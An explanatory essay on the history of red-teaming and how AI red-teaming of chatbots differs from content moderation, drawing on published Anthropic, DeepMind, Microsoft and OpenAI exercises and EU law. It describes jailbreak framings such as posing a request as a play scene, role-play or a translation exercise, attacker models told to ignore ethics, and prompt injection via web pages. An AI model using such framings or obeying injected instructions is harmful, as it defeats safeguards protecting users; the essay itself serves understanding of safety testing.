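# Red-teaming of AI systems: what the term covers and how it differs from content moderation

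## What a red team is and where the term comes from

Red-teaming means having people or machines probe a system as an adversary would, to find failures so that someone can report and fix them. Content moderation means reviewing existing material against rules to decide whether to keep, limit, label or remove it. These are working definitions, which later sections test against official wording and what red-teamers and moderators do.

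Red-teaming and content moderation can look alike. Suppose a company runs both a social network and a chatbot, and two of its employees are looking at the same hateful paragraph. One is a moderator deciding whether a user's post, which other people may already have read, stays up. The other is a red-teamer who has just got the chatbot to write the paragraph and is noting down how she did it. Deleting her copy wouldn't solve anything, because a customer could get the same thing out of the chatbot tomorrow.

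*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists harms that red teamers and content moderators both deal with, including graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation. Companies also staff the two jobs in similar ways, first with their own employees and then with outside contractors.

### Models, prompts and safeguards

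A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of existing material, and it uses the statistical patterns in that material to respond to a person's prompt, usually a question or an instruction in ordinary language. The response is called the output. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, lets people use a large language model, a generative model for text, through a chat window.

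Such a program is hard to test. People can type anything, so no tester can try every possible prompt. Most chatbots also choose among likely wordings partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a different answer the second time, and one harmless reply is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

A content policy is a developer's written rules about what the model should not produce. A safeguard is any measure meant to enforce those rules. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it further on examples in which the right answer to a dangerous request is a refusal. Other safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that scans prompts or answers and blocks the bad ones.

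A tester has to probe a model's safeguards as well as the model, because safeguards can cause failures of their own. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, recounts the common explanation that a hidden step had added words about diversity to users' prompts. Google had a reason for the step, since without it a request for pictures of chief executives might return only white men.

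A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a model might refuse a plain request for a hateful speech but write it when the request is presented as a scene in a play about a demagogue. Many failures happen without a jailbreak. As Gillespie and colleagues point out, users can get biased or vile answers from a model without intending to, so red-teamers sometimes play ordinary or vulnerable users instead of attackers.

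### Playing the enemy

The US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own people acted as the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal use of "red team" to at least the 1960s, when the red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union against a blue team representing the United States. An early example is a crisis game on Berlin that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US military, ran in September 1961 with a Red Team and a Blue Team of about four players each. The catalogue entry for the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I 62 Final Report* describes this game, although the report's title refers to a different exercise.

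The Sigma games show how such an exercise worked. The Pentagon ran ten of them between 1962 and 1967 to explore the conflict in Southeast Asia. According to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I 64 Final Report*, the April 1964 game lasted four days and had three teams of about fifteen players from government, the military and the intelligence agencies. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a recorded event about the series, describes the procedure. Each team received a scenario and responded as the government it represented, in written messages that set out its military and political moves. A control team of experts judged the moves, updated the scenario and asked for another round. At the end, all the players met to discuss the outcome.

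Sources differ on where the "red" in "red team" comes from. Gillespie and colleagues give the usual explanation, that it referred to the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it further back, to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its enemy. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) derives the term from the standard map symbols of NATO and the US military. In the April 1964 game, red stood for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, blue for the United States and South Vietnam, and yellow for communist China. So red cannot have meant only the Soviets, or communists in general. It looks more like a label for the opponent in the scenario, which during the Cold War was very often the Soviet Union.

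The practice is older than any of these colour names. Micah Zenko, whose book on red teams most later histories cite, begins with the Devil's Advocate, an official whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against candidates for sainthood. *Friendly Fire* (Hoffman, 2015), a review of the book, repeats its thirteenth-century date for the office, while an essay by Roya Pakzad that Singh and colleagues cite puts it in the sixteenth. The parallel with red teams holds on either date, because the Church had one of its own members look for reasons against a decision it wanted to make.

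By the early 2000s the Pentagon's advisers were using the word nearly that broadly. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) describes red teams as groups that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. It includes people who play an adversary, people who argue the contrary case, and boards of outsiders who offer independent judgment. The report acknowledges that this is an expanded notion and that the term in its current use is "relatively new". After the invasion of Iraq, the US Army began to teach red teaming in this broad sense at Fort Leavenworth. A former member of US Central Command's red team wrote in War on the Rocks that the job was to expose flawed logic before it became part of a war plan.

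In both the narrow and the broad sense, red teaming requires an adversary who is free to win and someone who listens afterwards. The Defense Science Board task force illustrates the need for a free adversary with the Japanese navy's May 1942 rehearsal for the Battle of Midway. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, overruled the umpires when their decisions went against the Japanese side. Someone also asked how the main carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did in the battle, but the reply was vague and the planners moved on.

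The Sigma games had the opposite problem. Their players correctly predicted that bombing would not end the war and that more than 500,000 American troops would end up in a long, unpopular conflict. They also predicted the date of the first Marine landing at Da Nang to within two weeks. Speakers at the Hoover Institution event found little evidence that these predictions changed policy.

### Breaking into one's own computers

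The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, with the first red teams for classified computer systems. These teams were made up of independent evaluators who imitated attackers and reported the weaknesses that needed repair. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work.

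Many of the people who could do this work had learned their skills by breaking the law, or coming close to it. Singh and colleagues describe how their standing slowly changed. In the 1980s, the press and governments mostly portrayed hackers as criminals. In 1998, the US Senate invited members of a hacker collective, L0pht, to testify about weak security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws.

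A red team of this kind is hired to break into an organisation. It may begin with a convincing email to an employee or a visit to the building. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, the transcript of a talk about his book, Zenko describes intruders who slip in through the door smokers use or claim to have come for a job interview. Once they have access, the testers look for technical flaws, exploit them and move from one machine to the next towards an agreed goal, such as a confidential file. The organisation's own defenders, the blue team, try to notice and stop them.

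Security red teaming follows the military arrangement, in which the defender appoints an adversary who must report back on what happened. But a wargame tests a plan through imaginary fighting, while a security red team tests a working network by actually breaking into it. That takes technical skill and some talent for deceiving people, whereas the Sigma players needed a feel for how Hanoi might think. Success is also easier to judge, because an intruder can show that they obtained a file, while a panel of experts had to decide whether a move in the Sigma games would have worked.

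Breaking in is the less informative part of a red team exercise. The professional intruders Zenko interviewed told him they never failed, and he mentions a round of covert tests in which US government testers got fake explosives and guns past airport screeners on 67 of 70 attempts. When attackers nearly always succeed, the client learns little from another success. A list of corrective measures in order of priority is more useful, but even a good list can be ignored. Zenko describes how the Federal Aviation Administration's red team repeatedly smuggled items past airport security in the 1990s using very simple methods. The team reported each success up the chain of command, but almost nothing changed.

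### Asking a model for the wrong thing

Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. According to Singh and colleagues, the team expanded its work from security flaws to failures such as offensive or false content. Other developers were also red-teaming their systems before ChatGPT made the subject famous. In February 2022 Google DeepMind described a method in which one language model writes test prompts for another. In April OpenAI reported asking outside experts to look for bias, harassment and explicit material in the output of its image generator DALL·E 2. In August Anthropic described telling several hundred crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to "make the AI behave badly". It released the resulting 38,961 attacks as a public dataset.

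The term spread quickly after that. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference in the United States. That October, an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as structured testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities", including harmful outputs.

AI developers still appoint someone to attack the product and write up what worked, so that colleagues can strengthen the safeguards. Red-teamers still look for ordinary security holes in AI systems, and they now also test what the model will produce when somebody asks. In earlier security work, the danger was mostly that an outsider would get in or that users would post something vile, whereas now the company's own product may generate vile material. An industry practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues thought this called for a higher standard, because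 the public may take the output as the company's own speech.

The skills needed also changed. Anthropic's crowdworkers had no special training, and the organisers at DEF CON lowered the technical barriers enough for children to take part. Many attacks require only skill with language. Others require knowledge that few programmers have, such as chemistry or which phrases count as slurs in a particular town. Testers also have to imagine users who mean no harm. Another practitioner told Singh's team that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." The older traditions are less help here because they developed around spies and burglars.

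Researchers disagree about whether this is still red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues think the AI field has reduced a critical-thinking exercise to a search for flaws in finished models. They think a real red team would start much earlier, by asking whether anyone should build the system at all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) is more accepting of the new usage. It describes AI red-teaming as a specialised practice that grew out of cybersecurity red-teaming but has neglected parts of it, such as testing a system's non-AI components.

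The history only partly supports the purists. The military came to use red teams to question assumptions, but red teams in the exercises of the 1960s already played the opponent, and the Defense Science Board task force named attacks on computer systems as one setting for a red team. A person who tries to talk a chatbot into something forbidden fits that side of the tradition well enough. The purists' stronger complaint is about scope, because a red team that looks only at the model will miss failures that come from the software, staff and customers around it.

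The new kind of breach has no real precedent in the earlier settings. Unlike a stolen file, which is proof of a breach in itself, a paragraph from a chatbot is a breach only if it breaks a rule about content. Somebody has to read it and decide whether it is hateful, dangerous, or merely rude. In Anthropic's project, the crowdworkers who wrote the attacks also judged the answers, relying on their own sense of what was harmful. Often there were no rules at the start. Gillespie and colleagues report that companies began red-teaming while their design teams were still wondering which harms to look for, and that the testers had to draw up their own lists.

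## What happens in a red-teaming exercise

Gillespie and colleagues divide the red-teamer's work into three tasks: taking on the persona of someone who might misuse the system, inventing a plan that this person could follow, and judging whether the output is harmful. Before this work starts, someone has to choose which system to attack and which harms to look for. Afterwards, someone must record what worked and report it to the people who can fix the system, and then the testing begins again.

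Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, describes one early exercise in enough detail to follow it through most of these steps. In that exercise, 324 crowdworkers in the United States produced the 38,961 attacks that the company later released.

### Choosing the target and the threat

Anthropic's target was a chat assistant in twelve versions. It came in three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and each size had four degrees of protection. The least protected version had only one sample conversation showing how an assistant replies. Another had fourteen samples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A more cautious version drafted sixteen replies each time and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The last had gone through reinforcement learning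 from human feedback, which adjusts a model until its replies score well with a scoring model built from people's choices. The researchers assigned versions at random and did not tell the workers which one they had.

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what means, and which harms the developer fears. Anthropic's threat model in this project was very loose and amounted to any user trying to get any kind of harmful output.

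Anthropic worked quite differently in 2023, when it tested whether its models could help someone cause biological harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the procedure. Anthropic and outside specialists first agreed on which kinds of misuse mattered most, which barriers currently stop people, and which tasks would show that a model could remove those barriers. Biosecurity experts then spent more than 150 hours over six months probing the model, after Anthropic had taught them how to jailbreak it. A threat model this specific changes what counts as a finding. A crowdworker would have succeeded by getting one alarming paragraph, but the biosecurity team could learn little from it, because a real attacker would need precise and reliable information across many tasks.

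Testers may also attack either a bare model or a finished product, and Microsoft tried both. In October 2022 it learned of GPT-4, OpenAI's then unreleased language model, and brought together more than 20 of its own specialists in law, policy, security, engineering and other fields. They attacked the model before Microsoft had added any safeguards, aiming to find as many kinds of failure as possible. A small group of national security specialists also got access, and the team interviewed them about what they found. More than 50 Microsoft specialists took part in the next round, against Bing Chat, the company's first product to include GPT-4. This time the safeguards were in place, and the testers worked from a list of known risks but still found new ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft concluded that it needed both rounds because many risks depend on the application in which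 people use the model.

### Instructions and personas

Ganguli and colleagues gave Anthropic's crowdworkers fairly short instructions. They told workers to make the assistant behave badly but didn't specify who the workers should pretend to be. They provided a few sample topics and let workers choose their own, asking them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. They also warned workers about upsetting content.

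A red-teamer with a more specific brief may have to play a particular kind of person, and Gillespie and colleagues give the examples of an online harasser, a sex trafficker, a racist and a terrorist. Few testers know from experience how such people talk or what they would want from a chatbot, so they may have to study a hateful group before writing prompts that use its vocabulary and pursue its aims. One red-teamer quoted in the essay said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." The essay describes the work as "deliberately engaging in transgressive, uncomfortable, unethical, immoral, or harmful activities", which includes thinking like a harasser or feeling like a target of discrimination.

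A red-teamer deliberately tries to make the model produce vile material, unlike the many people who come across such material at work without wanting to. If the model keeps refusing, she has failed at her immediate task, though the developer may be pleased. The strain this work puts on testers is a separate subject.

Gillespie and colleagues also describe a different persona, a benign user whose circumstances put her at risk. Their example is a person with a history of eating disorders who asks for diet advice. Suppose the tester mentions the illness early in the chat and, several messages later, asks for help losing weight before a wedding. A meal plan might be a reasonable answer for most people, but it could help bring this user's illness back.

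The tester in that conversation has to imagine being vulnerable, rather than wanting to hurt anyone, and to know enough about eating disorders to see what is wrong with an answer that looks helpful. She doesn't need a jailbreak. A filter that scans for forbidden words would probably miss the problem. Developers now test specifically for this kind of failure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the company's published account of how it tested the model, has a separate section on disordered eating, next to one on suicide and self-harm.

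### From the plan to the conversation

Before each attack, Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote a short description of what they planned to try. The descriptions were meant to encourage creativity and keep each attack on one topic, but they also recorded the attacker's intention, which is hard to reconstruct from a transcript alone.

Then the worker talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a bad reply, since the model's wording was partly random. It also produced many pairs of replies with the worse one marked, which Anthropic later used.

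Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Paying by the set encouraged them to work quickly. Some found a formula for requesting insults and reused it repeatedly with one or two words changed, which made the dataset larger but added little new information. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

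The collection has some odd gaps. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, although the models had been trained on computer code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff got the assistant to produce offensive material by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the released data has no attacks of that type either. The researchers had kept the instructions loose so that workers would think for themselves, and they admit they did not know how to balance creativity and coverage.

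### Deciding what counts as a hit

At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0, "not successful", to 4, "very successful". The researchers did not define "harmful" because they thought the concept was too complex and subjective.

To find out how much these judgments depended on the judge, Ganguli and colleagues had three other people rate each of 1,000 of the conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale with the original attacker included. It rose to 0.55, the highest value they got, when they reduced the scale to yes or no and left out the attacker. They call this poor to fair agreement. The number of successful attacks in this dataset therefore depends partly on what particular people found objectionable.

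Crowdworkers who extract instructions for making a bomb or a drug also usually can't tell whether they would work, so an attack may seem successful when the model has produced confident-sounding nonsense. The researchers suggest asking outside organisations with the right expertise, as Anthropic did in its biosecurity work the following year.

When documenting the attacks, reviewers could label each one with up to two of twenty topics, including hate speech, self-harm and animal abuse. They used "Other" often enough that the researchers doubted any fixed list would be complete.

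### Repair and another round

Anthropic used the workers' choices between replies to train the scoring model. These choices came from attacks on one version of the assistant, the largest one that used the fourteen sample conversations. The trained model could rate any reply for harmlessness, and the two strongest safeguards in the study used it. Workers then attacked the versions with these safeguards.

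One safeguard, the fourteen samples of good behaviour, made almost no difference, although it had looked effective in Anthropic's earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. Ganguli and colleagues think the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a person who can change approach. By the scoring model's ratings, the versions trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. The version that discarded its worst drafts was the hardest to attack overall, but the researchers noticed that it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. A red-teamer who only wants to know whether the model can produce hate speech would count an evasive answer as a success, but the same answer might not help a customer with an ordinary question.

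Microsoft's Bing Chat red team worked in weekly sprints, each covering a few features and risks. It wrote up the results and worked with the teams that measured how common a problem was and built the safeguards. The measurement team could also use a single bad conversation to create a larger set of test cases. When the testers found something new, the group changed its priorities for the following weeks.

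By 2026 developers were keeping their old attacks to reuse. OpenAI describes regression testing for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, which means trying earlier jailbreaks again to check that they no longer work. This is sensible and takes little effort, but a good result needs careful interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that attacks built to defeat the company's older models will make those models look weak, so part of the new model's lead comes from the choice of attacks.

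### Letting a model do the attacking

Paying people to write attacks is slow and costly. Several months before Anthropic published its study, a team at DeepMind used a language model to write them instead. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a process with three stages.

They first had a language model continue a list of questions to ask someone, over and over, until they had half a million different questions. Next they put each question to the target, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Finally a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, estimated whether each reply was offensive. It flagged 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. (The Frontier Model Forum's summary gives roughly 500,000 as the number of questions that drew offensive replies. That is the number the attacker wrote.)

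The team then trained the attacker by rewarding it for questions that led to offensive replies. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of its questions succeeded. But 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot gave creepy answers when asked what it would do if it were invisible, and training rewarded the attacker for repeating the question. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of trained attackers, which tend to exploit a few successful patterns. Thousands of successful attacks that follow the same pattern show the developer only one flaw.

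Human and automated red-teaming found different problems. Perez and colleagues compared their results with an earlier collection in which paid human adversaries had tried to provoke chatbots. Of the human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with as few as 2.3% of the machine-generated ones. The people apparently relied on open provocation, while the machine's questions were often bland but still drew offensive replies. Of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies most likely to signal offence, 37 did not appear in the human collection. Some findings led directly to a fix. For example, one joke about dyslexic people occurred 546 times in the chatbot's training text, so DeepMind could remove it before training another model.

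The approach works best when the check is simple. In another run, the attacker sent 100,000 requests for phone numbers, and a plain search for digit patterns found 3,206 replies that contained one. Some were real helpline numbers given in the wrong context. The approach works less well when a model has to decide which groups to include in a test for prejudice. When the team had a model list groups that deserve equal respect, the list included gnomes and people who like brunch. The researchers recommend that a person review such results.

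Automated judges also make mistakes. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), no human volunteer got the chatbot to give a reply that the automated judge rated more likely than not to be toxic, and the paper presents this as evidence for the strength of automated attacks. Yet one of the paper's own examples, a reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans, received a toxicity probability of nearly 99% despite being hardly toxic. If the judge makes errors like this, an automated attacker can be rewarded for finding the judge's weaknesses instead of the chatbot's, and the volunteers' poor score is weaker evidence for automated attacks than it seems.

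In 2026 developers use both human and automated red-teaming. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attacker models, including one it calls GPT-Red, to write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had not helped produce Astra's training data, in case Astra had only learned to resist the attackers used in its training. Other attackers held conversations over several turns and adjusted their approach to the replies. OpenAI also drew some of its harder test conversations from human red-teaming. To train Astra to resist malicious instructions hidden in outside material such as web pages, OpenAI ran an automated attacker against the model during training.

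Anthropic reports that its own staff and outsiders red-teamed the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and concludes that breaking them is extremely difficult "(though not impossible)". Its card for Sonnet 5 also lists a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws.

### How much the instructions matter

An attacker model still needs instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Their instructions ranged from one line to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others did not define it at all. Instructions for people usually opened with an objective and often listed things they must not do. Those for models typically opened by assigning a role, such as expert red-teamer, and often added that no ethical constraints applied.

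The group then ran an experiment that varied the wording of the instructions and kept nearly everything else the same. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022 and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The detail could range from "physical harm" alone to the name of a particular poison. For each version, an attacker model wrote and automatically refined 100 prompts, which the researchers tried on five target models. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

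Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Attacks succeeded in 21.7% of cases when the instructions included examples, against 14.4% without them. Including a definition of harm was associated with a lower success rate, 15.1% against 18.7%. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium ones. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a formal definition may trigger a refusal.

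Describing the harm in more detail did not reliably make attempts more successful. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific, while for psychological harm it was highest at the most detailed level. One proposed explanation is that developers guard most heavily against some specific dangers, so a vaguer request is more likely to succeed.

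The figures on length, examples and definitions deserve some caution. The researchers controlled the area of harm and the level of detail, but they did not add or remove examples and definitions. Those came with the original five sets of instructions, which are a small sample and differ in many other ways. The attackers were also all models, so the results would not show whether reading a definition of harm bores a crowdworker or helps them understand the task. The researchers say that simulations cannot replace studies with human participants.

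The experiment still gives good reason to check what instructions the testers received before trusting a red-team report. In the researchers' statistical model, changing the area of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. Because these effects are similar in size, it is risky to compare two companies' results when their testers had different instructions. If nobody told the testers to look for psychological harm, a report that mentions none is weak evidence that the model is safe in that respect.

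### What is still deliberate

Gillespie and colleagues' description of deliberate engagement only partly fits when a model does the attacking. The process is still deliberate, since people decide to attack the system, write the instructions, pick the judge and choose the score at which an answer counts as harmful. DeepMind's judge also relied heavily on human work, because the team trained its classifier on the conversations from the earlier human exercise.

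When a program plays the attacker, that part of the work no longer requires human engagement. Nobody has to think like a trafficker to write the prompts, because a sentence in the program's instructions describes the role a human tester would have had to adopt. Gillespie and colleagues were describing what the work requires of a person, and the idea of acting against one's own morals doesn't obviously apply to a program following instructions. The broader working definition of red-teaming still applies, since it allows for machines as well as people.

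Automated red-teaming still involves people. Feffer and colleagues automated both the attacks and the scoring, but read samples of the output themselves, including narratives of murder and abuse. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that companies can fully automate judgments about contested and shifting topics. They also worry that automation may make the remaining human work less visible and divert money from caring for the people who do it.

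A benign user with a history of eating disorders is a useful test of how far automation can go. A model can play her in thousands of conversations, but a person has to decide that she belongs in the exercise and check whether the judge can identify an answer that would hurt her.

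## How red-teaming differs from content moderation

A content moderator may also deal with eating disorders, but usually in something a user has posted. If a member of a social network shares a starvation diet and another member reports it, the moderator reads the post and decides whether it stays up. She didn't ask anyone to write it, and her decision covers only that post. A red-teamer who plays a vulnerable user is trying to find out how a chatbot would treat anyone in that user's position.

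### What moderation includes

Scholars of online communities often use "moderation" to mean much more than decisions about posts. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) defines it as the "governance mechanisms that structure participation in a community to facilitate cooperation and prevent abuse". Its opening example is a community with very little moderation. In June 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* put an editorial about the Iraq War on its website and invited readers to rewrite it. At first they fought over whether the piece should support the war. By the second day some were posting hardcore pornography, and the newspaper closed the page less than 48 hours after opening it. Wikipedia also lets anyone edit but has mostly avoided this fate, and Grimmelmann attributes that to better moderation.

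Grimmelmann groups moderation techniques into excluding, pricing, organising and norm-setting. Under this definition, a $5 registration fee that deters casual troublemakers is moderation, even though nobody has reviewed a post. Most of these techniques have no counterpart in red-teaming, because a red team doesn't run a community. The two activities are most alike in organising, which includes deleting posts and filtering them so that readers see only a selection.

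Sarah Roberts, who studies people paid to moderate content, calls their work "commercial content moderation". Tarleton Gillespie wrote about how platforms moderate in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018). In a later essay on red-teaming, he and his colleagues draw partly on that book to describe how social media companies "discovered" that they needed human moderators. Users complained, journalists wrote about what they had found, and employees sometimes came across vile material themselves.

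### From a post to an appeal

Before the starvation diet post appears, a filter may compare it with a list of banned words or images, or a classifier may estimate how likely it is to break a rule. If the post gets through, other users may report it. Grimmelmann counts all of these participants as moderators. On YouTube they include everyone who flags a video, the algorithms that collate the reports, and the employees who then have to watch the video.

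A public authority can also start the process by issuing an order against illegal content. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022), which covers online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces, the order must explain why the item is illegal and include enough information to locate it, such as its exact web address.

Next, a person or a program compares the post with the platform's policy. The policy might ban posts that encourage eating disorders but allow people to describe their recovery, so the reviewer has to work out which kind this is. Grimmelmann thinks software does best with hard facts, such as how many messages someone has sent. Software costs more to set up than human review but much less per item. People usually judge better, and companies have relied on them to screen some images. His example is Whisper, an app that employed moderators in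 the Philippines to check pictures for gore, nudity and racism, among other things. But he points out that companies lower the cost of human review by outsourcing it as piecework, which makes it nearly as rigid as software.

The reviewer can keep or delete the post, but moderation under Article 3 of the Act also includes showing it to fewer people, cutting off the income it earns, and suspending the account that posted it.

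The user who wrote the post may then object. When a platform acts on an official order, it must tell the user, give reasons and explain what redress is available. The Act also provides for complaints to the platform and out-of-court dispute settlement. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of this part of the Act, includes Article 14. This article requires providers to describe their moderation policies and tools in their terms and conditions, including any "algorithmic decision-making and human review". These protections make sense because somebody wanted the post to stay up and the platform may have been wrong to remove it.

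### Does the EU definition cover a chatbot's answers?

Article 3 of the EU's Digital Services Act defines content moderation as the activities by which providers of intermediary services detect and deal with illegal content, or content that breaks their terms, "provided by recipients of the service". A recipient is a person or organisation that uses the service. The Act defines three basic kinds of intermediary service: those that transmit information provided by a recipient, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it.

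A chatbot's answer doesn't fit this wording easily, because the developer's model generates it and the user supplies only the prompt. On a plain reading, a developer that blocks a hateful paragraph from its own model is not doing content moderation in the Act's sense. Filtering prompts comes closer, because users provide them. Even so, it would count only if the chatbot were an intermediary service, since the Act does not apply to other services.

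The wording leaves some room for a broader reading, which a court might yet prefer. Article 3 refers to activities aimed "in particular" at material from users, so such material could be the main case rather than the only one. A chatbot that searches the web also resembles an online search engine, which the Act treats as an intermediary and which may return results "in any format". It is unclear whether an answer composed from several websites still counts as information provided by somebody else. Lawmakers settled on the wording before this question became pressing. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Digital Services Act* (2022), dates the regulation to 19 October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

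If a user copies a chatbot's paragraph into a post on a social network, the user has provided that text to the network, so the network's decision about the post is ordinary content moderation.

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed people in China who red-team AI systems or do closely related work. One interviewee's job is harder to classify. He oversaw a system at a large social media company that automatically wrote comments beneath users' posts, and he and three colleagues each monitored a different set of keywords. Their work was much like moderating user comments, except that no user wrote or submitted the comments. The EU definition would probably not cover the same arrangement on a European platform. The working definition of moderation, as reviewing existing material against rules, does cover it, because that definition applies regardless of who or what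 produced the material.

### The two jobs side by side

A typical day in each job differs in at least six ways.

| | Content moderation | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Who originates the material | Usually a user | The tester and the model together |
| When the work happens | After someone submits an item | Often before release |
| How the worker comes to the material | It arrives in a queue | She tries to provoke it |
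| What she decides | What should happen to this item or account | Whether the system failed, and how badly |
| What counts as success | Correct decisions, including leaving harmless items alone | A failure that was not known before |
| What follows | The item stays, becomes less visible or goes, and its author may appeal | Developers repair the system and testers attack it again |

These descriptions are useful, but most have exceptions. Moderators sometimes review text that a machine wrote, as the man with the keyword list did, so human authorship doesn't distinguish the two jobs. A better test is whether the worker helped to make the material. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) describe moderation as mainly observation, while red-teamers generate harmful content by getting around the model's safeguards. The difference is clearest in chatbot conversations,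 where a moderator reads what a customer and the model wrote, but a red-teamer has written the customer's half herself.

Neither of the usual labels, "reactive" for moderation and "proactive" for red-teaming, fits very well. Moderation includes filters that check posts before publication, and Grimmelmann treats timing as a choice moderators make. Checking everything beforehand applies the same rules to all posts but delays them. Waiting lets moderators concentrate on the posts that need attention, but risks leaving harmful ones up too long. European law mostly allows hosts to wait. They are generally not liable for illegal content they don't know about, as long as they act quickly once they do, and the Act imposes no general duty to monitor. A host may still search voluntarily, and doing so in good faith does not by itself remove this protection.

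Red-teaming also continues after release, through bug bounties and repeated attacks on products that people already use, so the difference in timing is better explained by the material each practice needs. A moderator needs an item that a user has submitted or that a system has produced for a user, while a red team can start before the product has any users.

Some content moderators search for material as well as receiving it, for instance when they look for other accounts run by a person they have just banned. They are searching through things people have already posted, so they mostly need to recognise patterns. Red-teamers search through what a model could be made to write. Nearly all of that text doesn't exist yet, so they need to invent situations that might produce it.

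A content moderator and a red-teamer may ask the same question about a paragraph, such as whether it breaks the rule on hate speech, but they use the answer for different purposes. If a moderator wrongly says yes, someone loses a post and may have good reason to complain. A red-teamer's mistake doesn't harm an author, but it may send engineers after a problem that doesn't exist or leave a real one in the product. Appeals are therefore central to moderation, while a red team needs a second opinion and a way to reproduce the result.

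Repetition is also more useful in content moderation than in red-teaming. When a moderator removes 100 copies of the same threat, each removal helps because each copy could have frightened somebody. A red-teamer who uses the same trick 100 times to make a model produce that threat has one finding, plus some evidence that the trick is reliable.

Red-teaming and moderation overlap more in their follow-up than the other contrasts suggest. Moderation teams, like red teams, can learn from their cases, and a platform may rewrite a rule that reviewers keep disagreeing about. But a moderator has finished with the starvation diet case once she has made the right decision, whereas a red team's finding is of little use until somebody changes the chatbot.

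### An invented example

In this invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations in a week, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The company's filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The filter catches 950 harmful conversations and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 1%. Fewer than 9% of the 10,940 flagged conversations are harmful. If the company blocks everything the filter flags, it interrupts more than ten harmless conversations for each harmful one it stops. If people review the flags first, they spend most of their time on harmless conversations.

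A single accuracy figure would hide this. The filter is right about nearly 99% of conversations, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%. The company has to decide how many users it will wrongly block to catch one more harmful conversation. A more lenient setting might reduce the false alarms to 999 but let 200 harmful conversations through. Neither setting is obviously correct, and the choice depends partly on how bad the harm is.

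Now the company brings in a red team. Its members make 200 attempts to get harmful material past the filter, and 12 succeed. All 12 present the request as a translation exercise.

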